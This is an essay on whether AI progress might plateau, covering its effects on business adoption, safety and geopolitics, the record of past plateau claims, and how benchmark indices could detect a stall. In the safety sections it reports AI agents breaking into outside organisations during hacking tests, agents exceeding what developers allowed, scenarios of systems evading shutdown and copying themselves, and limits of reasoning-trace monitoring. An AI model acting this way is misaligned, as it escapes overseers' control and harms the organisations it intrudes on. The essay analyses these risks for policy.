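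Faster coding also doesn't lead to an equal increase in finished software. Suppose programmers spend 30 per cent of a project writing code, and the rest agreeing what to build, testing it and getting customers to use it. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the project takes 85 per cent as long as before, and the company can finish about 18 per cent more projects. Even if writing code took no time, the company could finish only about 43 per cent more. To gain more than that, it would have to change how it does the other 70 per cent of the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe that kind of change as slow.

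A plateau could make this process easier. If a hospital needs a year to test an AI system, and a better one appears every few months, the system is outdated by the time it is approved. With stable models, the results would still apply when the test ended. Staff training would also stay useful for longer, and managers would have less reason to wait for the next version before buying. In "A bright winter", the slower pace gives most people time to adapt, and doctors learn to cross-check AI's recommendations.

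It could also make adoption harder. After a crash, fewer start-ups would be building products for small markets, and companies would have less money to reorganise. The passage of time wouldn't be enough to establish who pays when AI makes a harmful mistake. In "Slow Burn", these obstacles keep AI's contribution to growth minimal until 2030. The Government Office for Science says that if they persist, AI's economic legacy could be as modest as that of computers and communications technology in the 1990s.

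Suppose that making full use of existing AI would raise a company's output by 10 per cent, and that the share of the economy in companies that do so rises from 20 to 70 per cent over ten years. Total output would then increase by about 5 per cent, or half a percentage point a year, even if the models did not improve. If full use raised output by 40 per cent, the gain would be about 1.7 percentage points a year, which would be large for a rich country.

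A later essay, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect how long a hospital needs to change its procedures. A better objection is the evidence from chatbots and programming, which suggests that an estimate of decades is too long for work that people can easily check or safely get wrong, though it may be about right for surgery.

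### An accountancy practice from 2027 to 2031

All figures in the following example are invented. A small accountancy practice has 20 staff and 600 clients, mostly shops, builders and restaurants. From 2027 on, AI models stay at the level of late 2026. The table shows the hours of work per client each year.

| Work | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 20 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
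| Preparing accounts and tax returns | 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Checking and correcting | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Advice, questions and missing documents | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **50** | **46** | **34** | **27** |

In 2027, the staff let an AI system match bank payments to invoices. It does in minutes what used to take hours, but it records a £20,000 loan from a restaurant owner's mother as income. The owner would have paid tax on the loan if a member of staff hadn't noticed the error. The partners now want someone to check every entry, so checking takes longer than before and the total time falls by only 8 per cent.

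By 2029, the staff know the system's usual mistakes. It still can't tell a family loan from a large catering order, but the bookkeeping software now flags any large round sum that has no invoice. A new model every few months would have made different mistakes, which the staff would have had to learn too. Because the model stays the same, they are surprised less often as they add to their list of known problems.

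In 2030, the practice moves to an open-weight model on its own computer. This wins over several clients who didn't want their records to leave the building. The move saves little money. If AI cost £40 per client in 2027 and only chips improved, it would cost about £14 in 2031, which is trivial beside the 23 hours of work it saves. Lower costs matter more for jobs that nobody did before. The practice can now afford to have AI check every invoice for errors all year, instead of just a sample in spring.

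Competing practices have the same tools, so fees fall and clients get much of the benefit. By 2031, the practice has attracted 800 clients, who need 21,600 hours of work a year. If each person does 1,500 hours of client work, 15 people are enough. Nobody has lost a job, because ten people have retired or left over the five years, as they would have anyway, and the partners have hired five trainees instead of ten.

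The five people the practice didn't hire will never know that they would have worked there. Trainees used to learn what normal accounts look like by doing the bookkeeping, which helped them spot strange ones later. The partners must now find another way to teach them, or the practice will eventually have too few people who can check the AI's work.

The effect on jobs depends heavily on how much time AI saves. If output per hour rose by only 26 per cent, as in the trials with software developers, each client would still take about 40 hours. The practice would then have to hire, because it would need 21 people to serve its 800 clients.

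Even with the larger savings, the gains would slow after 2031. By then, output per hour would have risen by 85 per cent in five years without a better model. If AI then took over all the remaining bookkeeping and preparation, each client would still need 17 hours of a person's time, and output per hour could rise by at most another 59 per cent. To raise output beyond that, the practice would need an AI system that it trusted to check its own work, or clients who sent their receipts without being reminded.

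## Would a plateau make AI less dangerous?

The accountants in the example caught more errors over time because they got to know one system well. Safety researchers, regulators and security teams could benefit from a plateau in the same way. But current systems can already do serious harm, and a plateau could end abruptly with a kind of AI nobody has experience with.

### What people could do with the time

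A plateau could give testers more time to find rare failures. If a system completes n tasks without a serious failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, they need about three million failure-free tasks. Much of that evidence no longer applies when a developer replaces the model after a few months, but in a plateau the record could keep growing for years. This record would be less useful against attackers, who deliberately look for the tasks on which a system fails.

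More time would also help with alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI radically transforms the world within a few years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual change. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both groups agree that nobody has solved alignment and expect tests to keep missing some misbehaviour.

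A plateau could also give laws time to catch up, since legislators would find it easier to write rules for systems that stayed much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, as Derek Thompson reports, that new technologies normally go through a chaotic, unsafe period before regulators impose order, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining.

Companies would also lose less by being careful. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, a developer that spends seven extra months on testing releases a model that can handle tasks only half as long as its rival's can. During a plateau, the developer would lose only some sales from the same delay. Governments might also race less intensely. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, defence analysts conclude that AI won't bring a decisive military advantage, although the US and China keep investing in it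 for cyber operations.

A plateau would probably help most in computer security. A given AI system can find only some of the flaws in a program, and defenders can use the same system to find and fix them first. While AI keeps improving, each new model can find more flaws. If it stops improving, the fixes last because no new model exposes further flaws. Only organisations that install the fixes are protected, and a hospital with 15-year-old equipment may not be able to install them.

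### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

If AI stalled at its 2026 level, these abilities would remain. The incidents are weaker evidence about everyday use because they happened in hacking tests. Developers can also repair their test environments. But other people could make similar mistakes with the same models, and more of them could afford large groups of agents. If chips kept giving 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year, the same budget would pay for 3.7 times as many agents after five years.

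Growing use could cancel out gains in safety. If developers halved the rate of serious incidents per use every year while use doubled every year, the annual number of incidents would stay the same.

### How the risks could grow without better models

The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Nobody can do that once a model's parameters are on the internet, so the risk would grow as open-weight models caught up with closed ones.

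The Government Office for Science scores security at 4 out of 5 in "Slow Burn" but only 2 in "Open Frontier", although AI is about equally capable in both. In "Slow Burn", defences generally keep pace with attacks. In "Open Frontier", AI systems run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources, coordinate many copies of themselves and evade shutdown. Open-weight models let more outsiders check for faults but also make safeguards easy to remove. Because the scores describe hypothetical scenarios, they illustrate how much could depend on access to models but don't measure it.

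Small organisations might suffer most. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Decentralised mayhem", ransomware overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments, and small firms have to buy protection from AI companies.

Safety research could also lose funding. Both UK scenarios include investment cuts that hold it back. Companies would still have a commercial reason to make agents more reliable, because few customers would let an agent handle their payments if it sometimes deleted their files. Companies would have less reason to pay for research on misuse by strangers, or on future systems that might never arrive.

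Governments might lose interest for similar reasons. In "Decentralised mayhem", policymakers see a late jump in ability as an isolated success. By then, public services rely on open-weight models to protect sensitive data, so governments are reluctant to restrict the models.

### The danger of a late breakthrough

A long plateau could make the next advance more abrupt. Developers normally scale up a new method over several years as they buy more chips. If they had kept building data centres during the plateau, they could skip much of that wait.

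Suppose a plateau lasts eight years and the stock of AI chips grows by 50 per cent a year, the rate 80,000 Hours thinks chip factories might support. The stock would then be about 26 times as large. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a 26-fold increase takes about two years. A developer with a new architecture could therefore make that increase in its first large training run.

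The size of this surplus depends on why progress stopped. It would be large if making models bigger had stopped improving them but customers kept paying for existing ones. It would be much smaller if chips were scarce, or if investors had left and nobody had replaced ageing hardware. Even a large stock of chips would be busy serving customers, and chips designed for transformers might run another kind of model poorly. Engineers would also need time to make the new method work at scale, so the jump would probably take months or longer.

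The Government Office for Science warns that slower progress could make a sudden breakthrough more likely to surprise institutions. It also says organisations could instead use the extra time to prepare.

Safety preparations made during a plateau might not suit the new system that ends it. Current language models write out intermediate steps, which people or programs can check for signs of wrongdoing. This check would be useless for a model that reasoned without words. A model that kept learning while in use could behave differently a month after passing its tests. Isolated test environments, limited access and reliable ways to shut a system down should carry over better. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such controls will help to manage AI's effects, but *AI 2027* predicts that they will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

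### Byrnes's argument

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a plateau in language models shouldn't reassure people. He expects some other kind of AI to transform the world more radically than language models ever could. The main arguments that such an AI could kill everyone predate language models and don't depend on them, so a plateau would at most postpone the danger. The delay might also be short, because 10 or 20 years is enough for researchers to invent, refine and scale techniques that don't exist yet.

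Byrnes would be slightly less worried if language models alone were enough to reach powerful AI. In early 2026, he said on the podcast Doom Debates that language models get most of their ability from imitating people. He expects their successors to rely much more on reinforcement learning and planning, as he believes the brain does. If a shop owner asked an AI system to improve the shop's online ratings, an imitator would tend to do what shopkeepers usually do, such as answering complaints. A system that looked for whatever raised the score might write fake reviews, unless its designers had found a way to make it care about honesty. Byrnes put the chance of doom at 90 per cent, with many caveats.

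In June 2026, he added a note to his essay saying he regretted using the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better at chess but will never take over the world. He claims that language models will always lack certain important abilities, even if they never stop improving at others. His argument therefore also applies if there is no plateau in the strict sense.

Liron objected that coding agents had become very capable and still did what he asked, then waited for the next instruction. Byrnes replied that a different kind of AI would have a different disposition. In incidents that became public that summer, language-model agents went well beyond what their developers had allowed, which weakens Liron's objection. The incidents fit Byrnes's view that more reinforcement learning makes AI less safe, but they don't establish that reinforcement learning caused them.

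One reader of the essay suggested that unknown algorithms might turn out to be easy to control. Byrnes answered that he was comparing language models with systems built around reinforcement learning, not with unknown algorithms. His pessimism therefore depends on having correctly guessed what will replace language models. Another reader expected progress to come from many small improvements, as it did in deep learning, which would let people learn from weak versions of the new system before strong ones arrived.

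The larger difficulty is that readers can't check Byrnes's central premise, that language models must fall short. He deliberately withholds his reasons because he fears they could help someone build dangerous AI. But his conditional argument doesn't depend on that premise. If a very different kind of AI does arrive, years of safe experience with language models will be poor evidence that it is safe too.

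Byrnes also thinks that a pause on giant training runs would probably backfire if the dangerous AI isn't a language model, because researchers would put more effort into new algorithms. A plateau could redirect effort in the same way. One reader replied that better coding and research assistants speed up the search for algorithms, so holding back the assistants would slow the search. Byrnes conceded that there were considerations on both sides, including the loss of profits that would have paid for research.

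### Power between states and companies

If the best models stopped improving, the leading companies would lose some of their advantage and customers would have more suppliers. This would make it harder for one company or government to control the most powerful AI, but it would also make safety agreements harder to maintain. Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10 per cent with five developers and about 45 per cent with 30.

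The Government Office for Science suggests that slower progress could help China overtake the US. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, companies compete more on price and industrial capacity, which suits China because it has plenty of energy and factories and deploys technology well at scale. In its "Open Frontier" scenario, Chinese systems become the default outside the US and Europe. Many countries then depend less on the US, but China effectively sets their technical standards, and their security depends on Chinese suppliers.

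In the "Slow Burn" scenario, the US still has a narrow lead in 2030, and export controls could hurt China more if a chip shortage had caused the plateau. The lead could matter most when the plateau ends, because the country with the most chips and electricity could scale up a new architecture first. Governments that expected this would have a reason to keep racing to build data centres even while models weren't improving.

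### Policies that don't depend on the forecast

The two groups in Asterisk support several of the same policies. Because they disagree so strongly about the future, their agreement is some evidence for these policies, though it comes from only a handful of people. The table shows how each policy could help, whichever group is right.

| Policy | If progress stalls | If progress continues |
|---|---|---|
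| Independent audits during and after training | Auditors find faults in models that people will use for years | Auditors find new dangers before release |
| Protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | Staff can reveal cuts to safety work | Staff can reveal rapid progress that a company keeps secret |
| Technical experts in government | Officials notice when dangerous abilities spread | Officials can check companies' claims |
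| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Known faults do less damage | Unfamiliar faults do less damage |
| Use of AI by defenders | Repairs stay effective for longer | Defenders gain experience before attacks get worse |

The effectiveness of limits on training compute depends more on the forecast. In "Decentralised mayhem", governments ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, then in a little over two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^27 operations while staying under that limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or test what models can do.

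Byrnes would rather researchers stopped publishing ideas that could lead to more powerful AI, although he expects this to gain only a little time. His proposal is compatible with the transparency both groups in Asterisk want, because they ask companies to disclose abilities, safety measures and incidents, not algorithms.

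## How have earlier announcements of a plateau fared?

Since 2022, people have repeatedly announced that AI was reaching a plateau, and each time it has kept improving. Some said that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, and others said that present methods could never lead to AGI. Either claim could still be true while AI as a whole keeps getting better, but headline writers often turned both into the claim that progress had stopped.

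### The wall of 2022

The best-known announcement is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in 2022. It opens with a failed forecast from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Radiologists still had their jobs when the essay appeared six years later.

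Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. He wants researchers to combine neural networks with classical AI, which reasons by explicit rules, although he doesn't expect even that to be enough.

The claim in Marcus's title failed about a year later, when GPT-4 appeared and was a significant advance on GPT-3, as a reader of his newsletter pointed out. His claim about AGI has not been settled. The mathematical proofs of 2026 give some support to his preference for mixed systems, because a language model proposed the steps and Lean, a program that follows explicit rules, checked them.

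### The disappointing models of late 2024

In November 2024, The Japan Times reported a growing belief in Silicon Valley that breakthroughs from large models might be slowing down. The evidence came mostly from unnamed people inside the companies. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* collects the main reports. OpenAI employees had told The Information that a new model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. They and other researchers blamed a shortage of good text and said synthetic data made the new model too much like the old ones.

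Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. As Obsolete points out, his new company had much less money than its rivals, so it would benefit if investors stopped believing in scale. But Sutskever had been one of the most influential believers in scaling, which makes his change of mind more credible.

Obsolete concluded that the returns to pretraining were levelling off but that progress in deep learning as a whole was not. Its main reason for the second conclusion was the reasoning model o1, then two months old. On three tests of science and mathematics, an ordinary model of similar size would have needed ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

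Obsolete's main worry was cost. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed the usual diminishing returns to inference compute, and OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the axis. o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-5, released less than a year later, cost a sixth as much.

The newspapers that reported a slowdown were probably right about Orion, but Orion was a poor guide to AI progress overall, which was speeding up at the time. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. At first, almost all of this acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025.

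### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Outsiders could only guess how much its pretraining had improved until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876. The loss fell less than half as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 as it had from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which fits what the employees had said.

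Anthropic's chief science officer replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He stressed that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, and he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article.

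| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at prediction, yet it scored below the two reasoning models, o1 and o3. Anyone who judged AI by GPT-4.5 would have thought progress was fading, but o3 came out less than two months later and was a large advance.

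GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI didn't have enough computing power in one place to scale up pretraining another tenfold by that summer, and it was under intense pressure to release something better. It therefore released GPT-5 as a reasoning model with less pretraining than its predecessor.

GPT-5 disappointed many people. In EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025), Brian Basgen of Emerson College asked whether language models might be "a plateau technology". He cited OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that the models had already saturated the chat use case. But chat is only one use, and GPT-5's large gains in mathematics were hard to see there. Basgen also wrote that language models still struggled with complex reasoning, but little more than a year later one of them helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

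### Had pretraining really slowed down?

Pretraining progress at OpenAI had apparently stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 in perplexity, almost three years later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. At the new rate, another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes about six months, instead of more than three and a half years.

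The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the acceleration as the end of a two-year period in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automated research. If this explanation is right, people who said that pretraining had slowed were correct, but many of them mistook one company's delay for a limit of the method. Part of the 2026 jump would also be catching up, which OpenAI can't repeat every year.

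The loss figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI measured them on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which may have distorted the figures. If each new token contains more text, it is harder to predict, so the loss could have stayed flat while the models improved.

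Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pretraining kept improving throughout and merely attracted less attention than reinforcement learning. But the chart plots loss against dates, and he would still like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether a tenfold increase in compute brings as large a gain as it used to.

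### Doubts about reaching AGI

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2025, three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that scaling up language models would lead to AGI, which is a different claim from saying that progress has plateaued. In the same survey, 79 per cent of respondents thought that perceptions of AI's abilities didn't match reality. Live Science reported the survey as scientists calling current models a "dead end". Some respondents cited the absence of GPT-5, which was released within months.

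Stuart Russell, who helped organise the survey report, said the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. He thought the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. OpenAI's loss figures support his claim about the gains from pretraining. But the survey's respondents also considered reasoning models promising, so they weren't predicting that AI would stop improving.

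The respondents' doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI is hard to test. If reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning led to AGI next year, the respondents could fairly say that scaling alone had not achieved it. If AGI still hadn't arrived by 2040, believers in scaling could say that nobody had yet built a large enough model.

Sutskever's position has the same difficulty, because he forecast that progress would depend on new ideas, which is compatible with fast progress. In 2024 he said that AI was "back in the age of wonder and discovery", and he later spoke of a return to an "age of research". According to the notes in *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, he told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that a hundred times as much compute would make some difference but wouldn't transform what models can do.

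So far the evidence is mixed. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Anthropic therefore made much of its recent progress without enormous training runs, as Sutskever would expect. OpenAI, however, says investment in compute is one of the main causes of its acceleration.

### Two verdicts from Stanford

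Two 2026 reports from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI seem to contradict each other. The *2026 AI Index Report* states that AI capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating. The institute also hosts the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. The AI100 report of 10 November concludes that scaling is running into limits on data and compute. The Next Web's headline was that scaling is "running out of road".

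The two agree more than the headline suggests. The AI100 panel thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing for the leading models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). It expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It also calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects equally big surprises if that pace continues (Lucy Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel was therefore describing a change of method that had begun with o1 two years earlier.

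The panel gave pretraining as an example of a method near its end, and warned that its report would be out of date by the time people read it. Twelve days later, OpenAI published loss figures which suggest that pretraining had been improving faster than at any time since 2022. That makes pretraining an odd example, but it doesn't refute the panel, because developers can make rapid progress until shortly before their data runs out.

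The AI Index has a weakness too, because one of its main pieces of evidence is a coding benchmark that is now saturated. The best score on it rose from 60 per cent to nearly 100 in a year. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the same report, warns of growing doubts about whether benchmarks are reliable.

### What the false alarms prove

Every earlier claim that AI progress had stopped was wrong. These failures are a good reason to distrust the kind of evidence behind them, especially one disappointing model or a slow period at one company. They are a weaker reason to think that no plateau will come, because people would make several premature announcements whether or not AI eventually stalled.

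The number of independent false alarms is also smaller than it seems. The reports about Orion, the reactions to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and many of the doubts about scaling in 2025 all concerned the same slow period in pretraining, mostly at OpenAI, so it makes more sense to count them as one false alarm than as four.

AI progress continued because developers found other ways to turn computation into ability. When pretraining slowed, they used reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. Pretraining then recovered with more chips and two years of research. Nobody knows how many more such ways there are. If we count these as two successes in two attempts, Laplace's rule gives a 75 per cent chance of success on the next attempt and a 60 per cent chance of success on both of the next two. These figures are very rough because there are so few cases, but they show that a considerable chance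 of failure can remain even after a perfect record.

### The sceptics' best reply

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that most of the evidence is test scores, and that a model can do much better on tests without becoming much more useful at work. Naam makes this case with the gap between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI, and he finds a similar gap at Google. Google's models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes. Benchmark-based estimates of that task length are 41 times as long, compared with 33 times at OpenAI.

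Figures from the wider economy support this. The AI100 panel found no sign of AI in macroeconomic data or company returns, and concluded that it "is not yet paying its way". The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports productivity gains of 14 to 26 per cent in customer support and software development, but weaker or negative effects on tasks that need more judgement. In nearly every business department, fewer than one company in ten uses AI agents.

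The economic figures are weak evidence about AI's abilities, because companies take years to change how they work. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, told Live Science that big technological advances have taken 10 to 20 years to produce big returns. But slow adoption can't account for much of the gap shown in Naam's data, because researchers at OpenAI and Google are skilled users with early access to the best models.

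But even Naam's data show improvement. They are evidence that AI is getting better at real work more slowly than at tests, which is a reason to expect less from the next rise in scores. AI could therefore stop becoming more useful at work while its benchmark scores kept rising.

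## Which signs would distinguish a plateau from continued progress?

Most false alarms about a plateau since 2022 came from a single disappointing model or a single flat score. Better evidence would come from a measure that keeps rising as long as AI keeps improving, whichever company is ahead and whatever method it uses. Two public measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, come close to this. Both were still rising quickly in late 2026, but either could flatten for reasons unrelated to a plateau.

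### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, too soon to show a trend over many years, so its index links many of them. Suppose models A and B are scored on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so A and C can be placed on the same scale even though they were never scored on the same benchmark. Epoch AI does this for all the models and benchmarks in its index at once and gives each model a single score.

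The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary. According to the website Globaia, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index when it adds models and tests, which can shift old scores by a few points.

According to Epoch AI, the record score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. An earlier analysis found that growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, slightly above the trend line's 165. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places. If the trend has held, the record in early December should be about 169.

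High scores on the index don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including those two, real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Naam thinks such gaps arise partly because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messiness of ordinary work.

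### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks. METR has skilled people do the tasks and times them, then lets each model try every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Finally, it fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

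p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The exponent b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 3 hours, so b is at most about 0.8. At that value, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40 per cent.

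When METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, a forum essay called *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and became more expensive to expand.

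METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived by November. But no model met METR's standard on open-ended work that requires judgement.

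The two measures show a fairly similar pace of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double about every 4.3 months. This similarity adds little confidence because both measures cover the same models, tested largely on tasks with clear answers.

### Three harder tests

Benchmark developers keep making harder tests, and models keep catching up. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

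ARC-AGI-3 places models in unfamiliar game-like environments where they have to work out the rules for themselves. People can solve all of them. The best score was 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026 and 30 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

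The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills with 71 short exercises and two simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. One, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. McFadyen and colleagues report that in spring 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both networks from start to finish.

All three tests are strong evidence of progress up to 2026, but the best scores on two of them have little or no room to rise. If the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 hardly rises next year, that won't show whether AI is still improving.

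### A rule for spotting a plateau

At 14 points a year, six months should add about 7 points to the ECI record. That is too little to judge progress by, because each score is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. If two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 4.5 points in either direction. The table shows the expected gain at three rates of progress, with the range that would contain the measured gain nine times out of ten.

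| Time between models | Continued progress (14 points a year) | Slowdown (7 points a year) | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 (2.5 to 11.5) | 3.5 (−1 to 8) | 0 (−4.5 to 4.5) |
| 12 months | 14 (9.5 to 18.5) | 7 (2.5 to 11.5) | 0 (−4.5 to 4.5) |
| 24 months | 28 (23.5 to 32.5) | 14 (9.5 to 18.5) | 0 (−4.5 to 4.5) |

After six months, the ranges for continued progress, a slowdown and a complete stop all overlap. It takes a year to tell continued progress from a complete stop, and up to two years to tell either of them from a slowdown.

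One simple rule is to suspect a plateau if the record rises by less than 5 points, roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, in twelve months. With errors of this size, the rule would almost never give a false alarm while progress continued at 14 points a year. At half that pace, it would give a false alarm about a quarter of the time. If progress stopped completely, the rule would take about eight months to detect the stop, because the twelve-month window would still include earlier gains.

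The rule fails its first historical test. GPT-4 set the record in March 2023, and by the end of February 2024 the record had risen only from 125.8 to 126.9 (126.2 to 126.5 in a later edition of the index). The rule would have raised an alarm in mid-March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, but by Epoch AI's dating, the pace of progress nearly doubled in April. The alarm would have lasted until 12 September, when OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record to 136.6.

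The record stood still because nobody released a clearly better model, and measurement error had little to do with it. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Since September 2024, new records have come every few months and the twelve-month gain has never fallen below 10 points, so the rule would have given no further alarms.

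A longer window would have avoided the mistake. If the rule had defined a plateau as a gain of less than 10 points in two years, it would not have been met by March 2025, two years after GPT-4, because the record had risen by 16 points. However, detecting a complete stop would take longer under this rule, about 15 months. A compromise of 7.5 points in 18 months would have avoided the false alarm only because o1-mini came out two days before the 18 months ended.

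Adding METR's horizon as a second measure would give only limited protection against false alarms, because both measures stop rising if nobody releases a better model. If two rules each gave a false alarm in one year out of five and their mistakes were independent, both would do so in the same year only once in 25 years. The two measures can also date the same change differently. Epoch AI found that METR's horizon began to grow 40 per cent faster in October 2024, half a year after the ECI sped up.

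Progress at other companies would not have settled the question either. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 115 in May 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 nine months later. This showed that companies other than OpenAI could still improve their models, but they could also do so during a plateau by catching up with the leader.

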